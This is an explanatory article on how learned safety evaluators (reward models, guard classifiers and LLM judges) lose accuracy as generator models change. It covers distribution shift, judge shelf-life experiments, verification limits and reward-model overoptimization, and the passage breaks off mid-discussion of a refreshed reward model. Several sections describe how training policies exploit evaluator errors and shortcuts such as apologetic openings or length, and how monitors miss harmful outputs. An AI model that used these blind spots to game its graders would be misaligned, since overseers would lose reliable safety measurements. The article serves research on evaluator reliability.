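# How learned safety evaluators lose accuracy as the AI models they judge change

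## What learned safety evaluators are and how they can lose accuracy

A learned safety evaluator is a trained model that scores or labels the outputs of another AI model, the generator. Developers of large language models depend on evaluators because the models write far more than people can read. Some evaluators provide the training signal for new models. Others count harmful answers in tests before release or block them after release.

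Developers train each evaluator on examples that particular models wrote at a particular time, but the models it judges change every few months. An evaluator that closely matched human labels on one year's outputs may match them much less well on the next year's. *Staleness* is a loss of accuracy that occurs because the outputs, or the standard for judging them, have changed since developers built the evaluator. *Evaluator drift* is a broader term for any change over time in an evaluator's error rates, including a change caused by replacing the evaluator.

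### Reward models, safety classifiers and LLM judges

A reward model scores answers, and another model trains on those scores. Reward models are usually used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides into three steps. First, people compare or rate samples of a model's answers. Developers then fit the reward model to those ratings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the generator (called the "policy" in that field) to maximize the average score its answers get from the reward model, often with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Human ratings affect this last step only through the reward model.

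The ratings are often choices between two answers. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, and that the gap between the two scores sets its confidence. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, mean 73% confidence that the first answer is better. Safety can also have its own score. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's method for GPT-5, in which one reward model rates how well an answer follows the content policy, from 0 to 1, and another rates its helpfulness on the same scale. GPT-5 is trained on the product of the two scores, so an answer with a safety score of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is and even if the 0 is a mistake.

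A safety classifier, or guard model, sorts prompts or outputs into categories such as harmful and harmless. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes in detail how one was built. The Qwen team gathered more than 1.19 million examples, some with human labels and some synthetic. Models with safety training rarely produce unsafe text, so the team got much of it from base models, which have had no such training. It also collected reasoning traces, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer, from DeepSeek-R1 and several of its own models. For the unlabelled data, several Qwen models voted on each label. The texts and labels therefore partly reflect the models available at the time.

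An LLM judge is a language model that follows written instructions to rate outputs or pick the better of two. Developers can prompt a strong general model to do this or fine-tune a smaller one. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training methods. A teacher model writes sample verdicts with explanations, which developers sort into correct and incorrect using the known right answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains the judge to imitate the correct ones. Direct preference optimisation trains it to favour correct verdicts over incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge for reaching the right verdict and does not use the teacher's explanations.

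These kinds overlap. Developers use LLM judges as reward models, and the Qwen team tried its classifier both as a training signal and as a filter on text while a model was still writing it. One company may run evaluators at every stage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that family of models, lists safety classifiers that help keep harmful material out of the training data, automatic graders in pre-release tests, and real-time scanning of certain conversations after release. Two of the three models also run with activation classifiers, which are small models that read the generator's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word, instead of the text. Researchers call a very simple activation classifier a probe.

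### Measuring an evaluator's accuracy

Suppose people have checked 1,000 outputs and found 100 of them harmful, and an evaluator has labelled the same 1,000.

| | Evaluator flags it | Evaluator passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless outputs | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Overall accuracy is 935 out of 1,000, or 93.5%, only 3.5 points above the 90% that an evaluator would score by passing everything. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the evaluator flags, here 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes, here 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, here 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71.

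Precision and F1 depend on how common harm is, and in safety work it is often very rare. OpenAI automatically labelled simulated conversations with its GPT-5.6 Sol model and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy, though it warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours. If the estimate is right, an evaluator with 99.9% specificity would raise about 100 false alarms per 100,000 turns and fewer than nine correct flags. An evaluator's F1 can therefore fall just because a generator has become safer.

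Most evaluators score each output and flag it if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that the evaluator scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. When AUROC is near 0.5, changing the threshold will not help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges against 6,642 human labels, reports values from 0.48 to 0.64 for one judge on one model's outputs under different attacks. The test was hard because people labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the easy refusals.

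Calibration is the match between an evaluator's stated confidence and how often it is right. If an evaluator is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Researchers measure miscalibration by sorting verdicts into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. This average, called the expected calibration error, was 14.5% for the reward model that LeVine and colleagues tested on familiar data. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that six of nine guard models tended to be overconfident. Overconfidence is a problem because a drop in confidence would otherwise be the easiest way to notice that an evaluator is judging inputs it handles poorly.

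### Why accuracy falls when the evaluator stays the same

A frozen evaluator keeps the same weights, prompt and threshold while the generators change. Its accuracy can still fall, because accuracy is an average over a set of outputs, and the mix of outputs depends on the generator.

An evaluator might correctly judge 95% of plain refusals but 60% of partial answers, which give the user some of what they asked for and hold back the rest. If a generator responds to a set of risky prompts with 90% refusals and 10% partial answers, the evaluator's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.915, or 91.5%. If a newer generator responds to the same prompts with 40% refusals and 60% partial answers, accuracy falls to 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.74, or 74%. The error rate roughly triples, from 8.5% to 26%, even though the evaluator's accuracy on each kind of answer is unchanged.

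The evaluator was already weak on partial answers when it judged the older generator. These answers made up a tenth of the outputs but accounted for 40 of every 85 errors, a concentration that can't be seen from the overall accuracy of 91.5%.

The percentages are invented, but generators have changed in this way. OpenAI trained o3 either to comply with a risky request or to refuse it. For GPT-5, it switched to "safe completions", which train the model to choose between a full answer, high-level guidance without the operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. OpenAI's automatic grader seems to have stayed accurate after the change, since it rated GPT-5 safer than o3 and so did the human reviewers whom Yuan and colleagues recruited. However, agreement about which of two models is safer is a weaker test of the grader than agreement about individual answers.

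A good validation score is weak evidence that a safety evaluator will be accurate on different data if the validation examples come from the same source as the training examples. In *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competition entry, one safety classifier scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on test data from a different distribution.

### Shifted inputs and shifted labels

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it works on later. If X is the evaluator's input (the prompt and answer together) and Y is the correct label, the joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X), and either factor can change.

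An input shift, or covariate shift, changes P(X), the mix of texts, but the correct label for any given text stays the same. (*Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses the term "pure covariate drift" for the strict case, in which P(Y | X) does not change at all.) A shift in the correct labels, usually called concept drift, changes P(Y | X), so the same text now has a different correct label. "Label shift" means something different. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines it as a change in P(Y), the overall share of each label, while the distribution of texts under each label stays the same. For example, label shift would occur if a generator produced the same sorts of harmful answer half as often.

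The refusal example is a pure input shift, but when OpenAI actually switched to safe completions, it also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The new policy permits, for example, a broad overview of how car thieves work. An evaluator trained under the old policy would face unfamiliar answers and label them by an outdated rule.

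A change in the answers can reduce a reward model's accuracy more than a change in the prompts. LeVine and colleagues took a reward model trained on English and translated its test items into French, Spanish and German. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when only the prompts were translated, and to 65.7% when only the answers were. Translation is a cruder change than a new generator, but the result suggests that changes in the answers deserve more attention.

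An input shift does no harm by itself, because an evaluator whose learned rule is right everywhere is right on any mix of texts. Statisticians have a version of this result for "well specified" models, which are those that could learn the true rule. Standard training of such models needs no correction for an input shift, according to *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023). *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the condition that the shift be well behaved, which roughly means that the new inputs must not be concentrated where there was almost no training data.

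When the inputs change, a learned evaluator loses accuracy on those where its rule is wrong or where it had too few training examples to settle the rule. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) describes a simulation in which two classifiers learned to tell patients from healthy people in a fairly young sample and were then tested on an older population. The flexible classifier also worked well on the older population. The other did not, because it could only draw a straight boundary and the one it had learned from the young sample was wrong for older people.

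A safety evaluator can similarly learn a faulty shortcut, such as treating answers that open with an apology as harmless. If the generator it judges apologises only when it refuses, the shortcut is nearly always right, and no test on that generator's outputs will expose it. The shortcut fails on a generator that apologises and then answers half the question. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. An evaluator's verdicts on borderline texts may also depend on incidental features of the training mix. The Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in training moved some borderline texts from "unsafe" to "safe".

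Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, turn the distinction into a calculation. They start from old data P and new data Q, and construct a shared distribution S of inputs that are common in both. Let R_P(x) be the expected error on input x under the old relation between inputs and labels, and R_Q(x) the same under the new one. The rise in error then splits into three terms:

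(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term is large when the new data contain more cases that were familiar but hard. The middle term measures change in the relation between inputs and labels, and the last measures poor performance on inputs that were rare or absent in training. In the refusal example, the middle term is zero, so the first and last terms account for the whole 17.5-point loss. If the middle term were large, new labels would be needed because the old ones would no longer describe the task.

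### Seven causes

An evaluator's accuracy can fall for at least seven reasons, and several can be at work at once.

1. New generators write differently. Tone, length and refusal style vary between models, and an evaluator's rule may lean on them. In the *Coin Flip* audit, the same classifier was right on as few as 45% of one model's answers to plain harmful requests and as many as 58% of another's, where guessing would score 50%.

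2. Training pushes a policy towards the evaluator's errors. The policy trains to raise its score, so any kind of answer that the evaluator overrates becomes more common. The input shift here is aimed at the evaluator's weak spots, even if nobody intended it.

3. The generator outgrows the evaluator's ability to check it. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on weaker models' mathematics answers all lost accuracy on stronger models' answers. Human labels have limits too: Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

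4. New behaviours do not fit the old labels. A partial answer is neither a refusal nor full compliance. An AI agent can also do harm through an action while its closing message reads innocently, which is why the tests of agents in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover actions as well as final responses.

5. The definition of harm changes. Five safety classifiers in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) had F1 scores of 0.11 to 0.60 against a definition they had not trained on, and 0.65 to 0.81 after retraining on it. Writing the new definition into a judge's prompt may not be enough, since Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that 13 LLM judges seldom changed their verdicts when a definition departed from their built-in notion of safety.

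6. The activations that a classifier reads change. An activation classifier fits the internals of one generator. Further training can rearrange those internals even where the generator's text looks the same as before.

7. Someone replaces the evaluator. A new grader or a revised prompt brings its own error rates, so scores can move while the generator stands still. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that readers should generally not compare its newest scores directly with those in older system cards.

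## Judges trained on older models' answers and tested on newer ones

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can check a judge's verdicts without human raters or a second judge. Singh and colleagues used such problems to test how well LLM judges grade answers from models newer than those whose answers they trained on. The first version of their paper, from September 2025, covered only mathematics. An expanded version, *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026), added multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

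### How the experiment worked

The mathematics problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 Olympiad-style problems. Nine open models each wrote 20 answers per problem. Four of the models were right in 17% to 26% of attempts, and the other five in 42% to 50%. The weaker group stood in for older generators and the stronger group for newer ones. An answer is called "weak" or "strong" according to which group wrote it, so a strong answer can still be wrong.

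Each test item had a problem, a right answer and a wrong answer, and the judge had to pick the right one. Both answers came from the same model, so the judge could not rely on differences in style between models. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so each judge saw every pair once in each order and scored only if it was right both times. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25% on average.

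Singh and colleagues turned three base models into judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B (8B means 8 billion parameters). GPT-4o wrote the sample verdicts for training. They trained each base model with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a combination of the two, once on weak answers and once on strong ones, which made 18 judges. The two training sets covered the same problems and held about 70,000 pairs each. No judge graded answers by its own base model.

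### Four measures of a judge's shelf life

Call a judge trained on weak answers the old judge, J_weak, and one trained on strong answers the refreshed judge, J_strong. Acc_weak and Acc_strong are a judge's accuracy on weak and strong answers to problems it has not seen. Singh and colleagues define four differences:

- FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak). This is the change in the old judge's accuracy when it moves from weak answers to strong ones.
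- RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak). This is what retraining gains on strong answers.
- BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak). This is what retraining gains or loses on weak answers.
- CompatibilityShift = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong). This is the change in the refreshed judge's accuracy when it moves from strong answers back to weak ones.

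Mistral-24B, trained with the combined method, had these accuracies:

| | Weak answers | Strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 71.41% | 65.21% |
| Refreshed judge | 68.52% | 71.14% |

Its FutureProof value is 65.21 − 71.41 = −6.20 points, the largest fall in the study. RefreshAdvantage is 71.14 − 65.21 = +5.93, so retraining recovered nearly all of the loss. BackCompatibility is 68.52 − 71.41 = −2.89, and CompatibilityShift is 68.52 − 71.14 = −2.62. Each judge did best on the kind of answer it had trained on, but the refreshed judge lost fewer points on weak answers than the old judge did on strong ones.

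### What the judges lost and what retraining recovered

FutureProof was negative for all nine combinations of base model and training method. The falls ranged from 0.9 to 6.2 points and averaged 3.6, with no consistent pattern by model size or training method. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend measuring FutureProof separately for each judge.

Retraining on strong answers improved accuracy in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Supervised fine-tuning alone added at most 2 points, while the other two methods added at least 4. According to the paper's text, the 7.6-point gain was for Mistral-24B and suggests that larger judges benefit more from fresh data. But the table of raw accuracies lists that gain for the smaller Ministral-8B, and the two models' gains under DPO are almost equal (4.3 and 4.4 points).

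The refreshed judges did only slightly worse on weak answers, on average. Their BackCompatibility values ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 and averaged −1.1, compared with an average gain of 4.1 points on strong answers. A developer who replaces an old judge with a refreshed one would usually gain more than they lose, but even a small change in error rates matters if the developer compares the judge's scores over time.

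The FutureProof values probably overstate staleness. Before any judge training, the three base models already scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong answers than on weak ones, which is about the same as the average fall among the old judges. Strong answers therefore seem harder to judge even for a model trained on neither kind, and training on weak answers left the gap roughly unchanged.

RefreshAdvantage is a better measure of staleness because it compares two judges on the same answers. Mistral-24B scored 38.0% on strong answers before training. Training it with the combined method raised this to 65.2% when the training data used weak answers and 71.1% when it used strong ones. Most of the benefit of the older data therefore carried over, giving 27 of the 33 points gained with fresh data.

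The losses were smaller outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in fields such as law, business and physics, the old judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong answers, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. The untrained models again lost about as much as the old judges. Singh and colleagues suggest the losses were smaller because these questions depend more on knowledge and less on long chains of reasoning.

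### Updating an old judge

A developer can train an old judge further on newer answers, which researchers call continual training, instead of training a new judge from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO, taking judges trained for three passes through the weak answers and adding one pass through the strong ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Base model | Answers | Old judge | Continually trained judge | Refreshed judge |
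|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 39.4 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| | Strong | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 56.4 | 55.3 | 57.2 |
| | Strong | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 68.6 | 66.8 | 66.3 |
| | Strong | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Singh and colleagues describe continual training as the more balanced option. The continually trained judges did have more even accuracy across the two kinds of answer than the old judges, but for two of the three models, this was partly because they did worse on weak answers.

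They also conclude that the advantage of training from scratch "largely disappears", but the raw accuracies contradict this. The refreshed judges beat the continually trained ones by 3.7 to 4.3 points on strong answers, and were either ahead or about half a point behind on weak answers. The near-zero values behind the conclusion match the differences between the continually trained judge and the old one. This means the extra training barely improved accuracy on strong answers for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B.

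Continual training might have done better with a longer run, since those judges made only one pass through the strong answers, while the refreshed judges made three. A looser setting, which let the judge move further from its starting point, made Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B worse on strong answers than they had been before the extra training.

### Unfamiliar questions

A judge may also face new questions. Singh and colleagues measured the effect by comparing accuracy on problems from the training set with accuracy on new problems. In both cases the answers were new and came from the same generators as the judge's training answers. Of the 18 judges, 17 did worse on new problems. The average loss was 4.9 points, larger than the average loss from moving to stronger generators. The refreshed Mistral-24B judge with the combined training lost the most, falling from 81.3% to 71.1%.

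This loss comes from training. The untrained models' scores on the two sets of problems differed by less than 2 points, so the new problems were not much harder. The loss may occur because judges partly memorize the correct final answers and match new answers against them. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests a judge on prompts from its training set will overestimate its accuracy on other prompts, even if every answer in the test is new.

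### Age, strength and subject

The experiment imitates the passage of time but does not separate it from changes in model size and ability. The stronger group's models were mostly newer, but some were also much larger, with up to 70 billion parameters compared with at most 9 billion in the weaker group. The weaker group was not entirely older, since it included Ministral-8B, which came out in October 2024, a month after two of the models in the stronger group. The results therefore show how a judge performs on answers from more capable models, but not that it would lose accuracy on a new model of the same ability that differed only in how it wrote.

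None of the judges evaluated safety. A mathematics judge checks an argument for mistakes, and the right answer never changes, whereas a safety judge applies a policy that may be revised, often to text whose meaning is plain. The average FutureProof loss was 3.6 points on one set of academic questions and 0.9 on another, so there is little reason to expect either figure to hold for harmful content. The method should transfer more easily, because anyone with trusted labels for an old and a new generator's outputs could train a safety evaluator on each set and measure both evaluators' accuracy on both sets.

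### Grading answers to questions the judge cannot solve

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why strong answers might be harder to judge, even for an untrained model. In the study, 15 models judged one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The judge saw one answer at a time, without an answer key, and had to call it correct or incorrect.

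Most judges reliably accepted right answers, whichever model wrote them, but their ability to reject wrong answers depended heavily on the generator. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Zhou and colleagues examined the mistakes and found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result looks like a good solution.

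A more capable judge did not fix this. As the generators became stronger, GPT-4o's advantage over the small Qwen2.5-7B shrank because both judges missed most of the errors. A safety evaluator that failed in the same way would miss a growing share of harmful answers.

The judge's own ability still generally matters. On problems of medium difficulty, Zhou and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between how often a model solved problems and how accurately it judged them. On hard problems the relationship was much weaker, and in mathematics accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges often worked out their own solution and compared it with the one they were judging, which works badly when their own solution is wrong. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39% of the cases where it rejected a right answer. Krumdick and colleagues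 (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had also found that a judge's performance depends considerably on whether it can answer the question itself.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, compared solving and judging in the same models. Their benchmark has 350 pairs of answers by GPT-4o, one right and one wrong, and a judge must again pick the right one in both orders. Overall, each model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the problems, but mathematics and coding came out in opposite ways (all figures are percentages):

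| Model | Maths, solving | Maths, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

The samples are small, with 56 pairs in mathematics and 42 in coding, and solving a problem once is not directly comparable to choosing correctly twice. But all four models show the same pattern, so being able to write a correct program evidently does not guarantee being able to spot the bug in someone else's.

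The mathematics columns fit an older idea, that checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Zhou and colleagues give the example of prime factors, which are hard to find but easy to multiply together. The shelf-life study also supports this idea. Ministral-8B solved only 26% of the DeepScaleR problems, but after DPO on weak answers it picked the right one of two strong answers, in both orders, 55% of the time. Before that training, it did so 29% of the time, barely above guessing. Specialised training can therefore make a model a useful judge of answers it could not have written. Tan and colleagues found the same with a judge fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 53.4% when judging GPT-4o's answers, up from 40.9% for the base model and close to the 56.6% that GPT-4o itself scored.

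Choosing between two answers is probably an easier test than giving a yes-or-no verdict, as in Zhou and colleagues' study, because the judge can rely on exactly one answer being right and look for the point where the two diverge. Safety evaluators usually have to judge a single output.

Judges have improved a great deal since 2024. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists JudgeBench scores of 93.5% for Kimi-K3 and 90.9% for Qwen 3.6-27B, though only 71.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores do not mean that the ability gap has closed, because the benchmark's answers still come from a 2024 model that is much weaker than a 2026 judge. Judging answers from an equally capable model is harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs of GPT-4o's answers but 44.8% on pairs that Tan and colleagues built in the same way from Sonnet's own answers.

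In two of the worked cases in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judges' marks with experts' marks on students' mathematics solutions, the judge gave too high a mark even when it had named the student's key error. Judges without an answer key also tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). A key helps with this second problem, but the paper also finds that judges relying only on a key mark down correct answers that the key leaves out. Many safety questions have no answer key.

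### How much human labelling a weaker judge can save

If a judge makes mistakes, people can label a sample of the outputs it judged, measure the judge's average error and correct for it. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) works out how much labelling this saves compared with using human labels alone.

Without some correction, a judge can rank models in the wrong order. For example, a judge might answer yes-or-no questions itself and mark other models by whether they agree with it. If those models all get right everything the judge gets right, every extra question a model gets right is one where it disagrees with the judge. The best model then receives the lowest mark, and the ranking is exactly reversed. Real cases are less extreme, but when Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate, supplied the answer key for a well-known multiple-choice exam, the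 ranking of the top ten models changed substantially.

Corrected estimates are right on average, but they still require human labels. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. However many outputs the judge labels, adding its labels improves precision by at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²). Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge's labels are correct at least half the time but no more often than the generator's outputs are good. The multiplier is then at most 2, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

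The theorem also applies to safety tests, where a "good" output is a safe one and the condition is easy to meet because most generators give safe answers to most prompts. Suppose a generator is safe 99% of the time and a judge is right 97% of the time. In every 100 outputs, the judge catches the one unsafe answer and wrongly flags three safe ones. Despite the judge's high accuracy, ρ² is only 0.24. Even with unlimited verdicts from it, developers would still need 76% as many human labels as they would without a judge.

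## Reward models that fall behind the model they are training

Unlike the judges in the mathematics experiments, a reward model influences the model it judges. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, and every round of training changes the answers the reward model has to score next. The reward model can therefore become out of date within a single training run.

### Why optimization is worse than ordinary drift

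A reward model learns from comparisons between answers written by an early policy, usually a model that has learned to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable, and after enough updates the policy writes answers that were rare or absent in those comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, points out that a reward model that fits the early policy's answers well may still behave poorly on the optimized policy's answers.

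Ordinary drift changes the mix of answers without regard to the reward model's mistakes, but optimization favours any mistake that raises the score. Suppose a reward model overrates 1 in 100 randomly sampled answers so badly that they outscore every good answer. If a developer generates 100 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that at least one of them is overrated is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so most of the answers the developer keeps are bad. Reinforcement learning has the same effect more gradually, by making overrated answers more common with each update.

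Safety scores have this problem too. GPT-5's training multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a harmful answer that wrongly got a safety score of 1 would earn its full helpfulness reward. Training would then make such answers more common.

An early demonstration used Atari games, whose built-in scores let researchers compare predicted reward with real performance. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who took the fully trained reward model from the best of several runs, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommend training the reward model in parallel with the agent, so that it learns from the situations the agent now reaches and people can correct loopholes as the agent finds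 them.

### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. "Overoptimization" means optimizing a policy for a reward model's score so far that the true quality of its answers falls. Human labels would have cost too much for the many measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

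They measured how far a policy π had moved from its starting point π_init with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_init) = E[log(π(y) / π_init(y))]

The average is over answers y written by π. The KL divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical. If every answer that π writes is 10 times as probable under π as under π_init, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats, using natural logarithms. The formulas use the square root of the divergence, d = √KL.

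One way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change, but the answers that survive come from a different distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n. The other way is reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured from a starting value of 0, followed a different curve for each:

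- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). It returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = exp(α/β − 1).

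With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which means choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives d = 3.16 and a gold score of only 0.66, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score. These constants are invented, but Gao and colleagues tested the formula on real data. They settled on it using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

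Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect two different problems. The first is noise, which lowers α. If a proxy score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, only half of any apparent gain is real. The true score would still keep rising, though, so noise cannot explain why it falls. They attribute most of the fall, and most of β, to the second problem, which is that the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and the policy will keep writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

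Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization. A larger policy did not make overoptimization worse, since policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring about stronger generators, but the evidence covers only two sizes of a 2022 model. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward.

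In these experiments, the usual penalty on KL divergence from the starting policy worked like stopping training early. It limited the damage but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. This result may depend on the training settings.

### What later work added to the curves

The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's verdicts and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, an obvious feature for a policy to exploit, did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse. Overoptimization persists without a reward model because the policy still learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

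Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the largest KL divergence the developer allows. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Leaving out a constant for how many answers are relevant to each prompt, the largest possible average gain is roughly

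σ√(2 min(K, log M))

The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of that many normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. The KL limit separately caps the gain at σ√(2K). Once K is well above log M, moving the policy further cannot increase the maximum gain but still risks overoptimization.

This makes extra data a weak remedy. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the range Aouad and colleagues tested, raises √log M by only about 40%. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true rewards, and the best score reached with each smaller reward model followed the predicted pattern closely (R² of 0.95 to 0.99). The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, though for the smallest reward model log M fitted about as well as √log M.

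The theory assumes that developers choose which answers to compare before learning anything about their rewards. It therefore describes a frozen reward model and gives no upper bound on the gain from collecting new comparisons as the policy improves. Gao and colleagues had estimated that gain from their own curve. If k successive reward models each cover an equal share of the distance d, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single reward model. Two reward models add 0.69βd, and four add twice that. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but they tested neither assumption.

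### A frozen reward model and a refreshed one

In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) measured reward-model accuracy at intervals during training. They took pairs of answers from the current policy and counted how often the reward model preferred the one with the higher true reward. Four of their tasks had a true reward that a program could calculate. One was to fit as many of 30 target words as possible into a 50-word answer, and another was to solve arithmetic expressions step by step.

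The frozen reward model had trained on 50,000 comparisons of early answers. Its accuracy fell on most tasks, most sharply on target words and arithmetic. At some points it was about 50%, no better than guessing, so the policy was training on noise.

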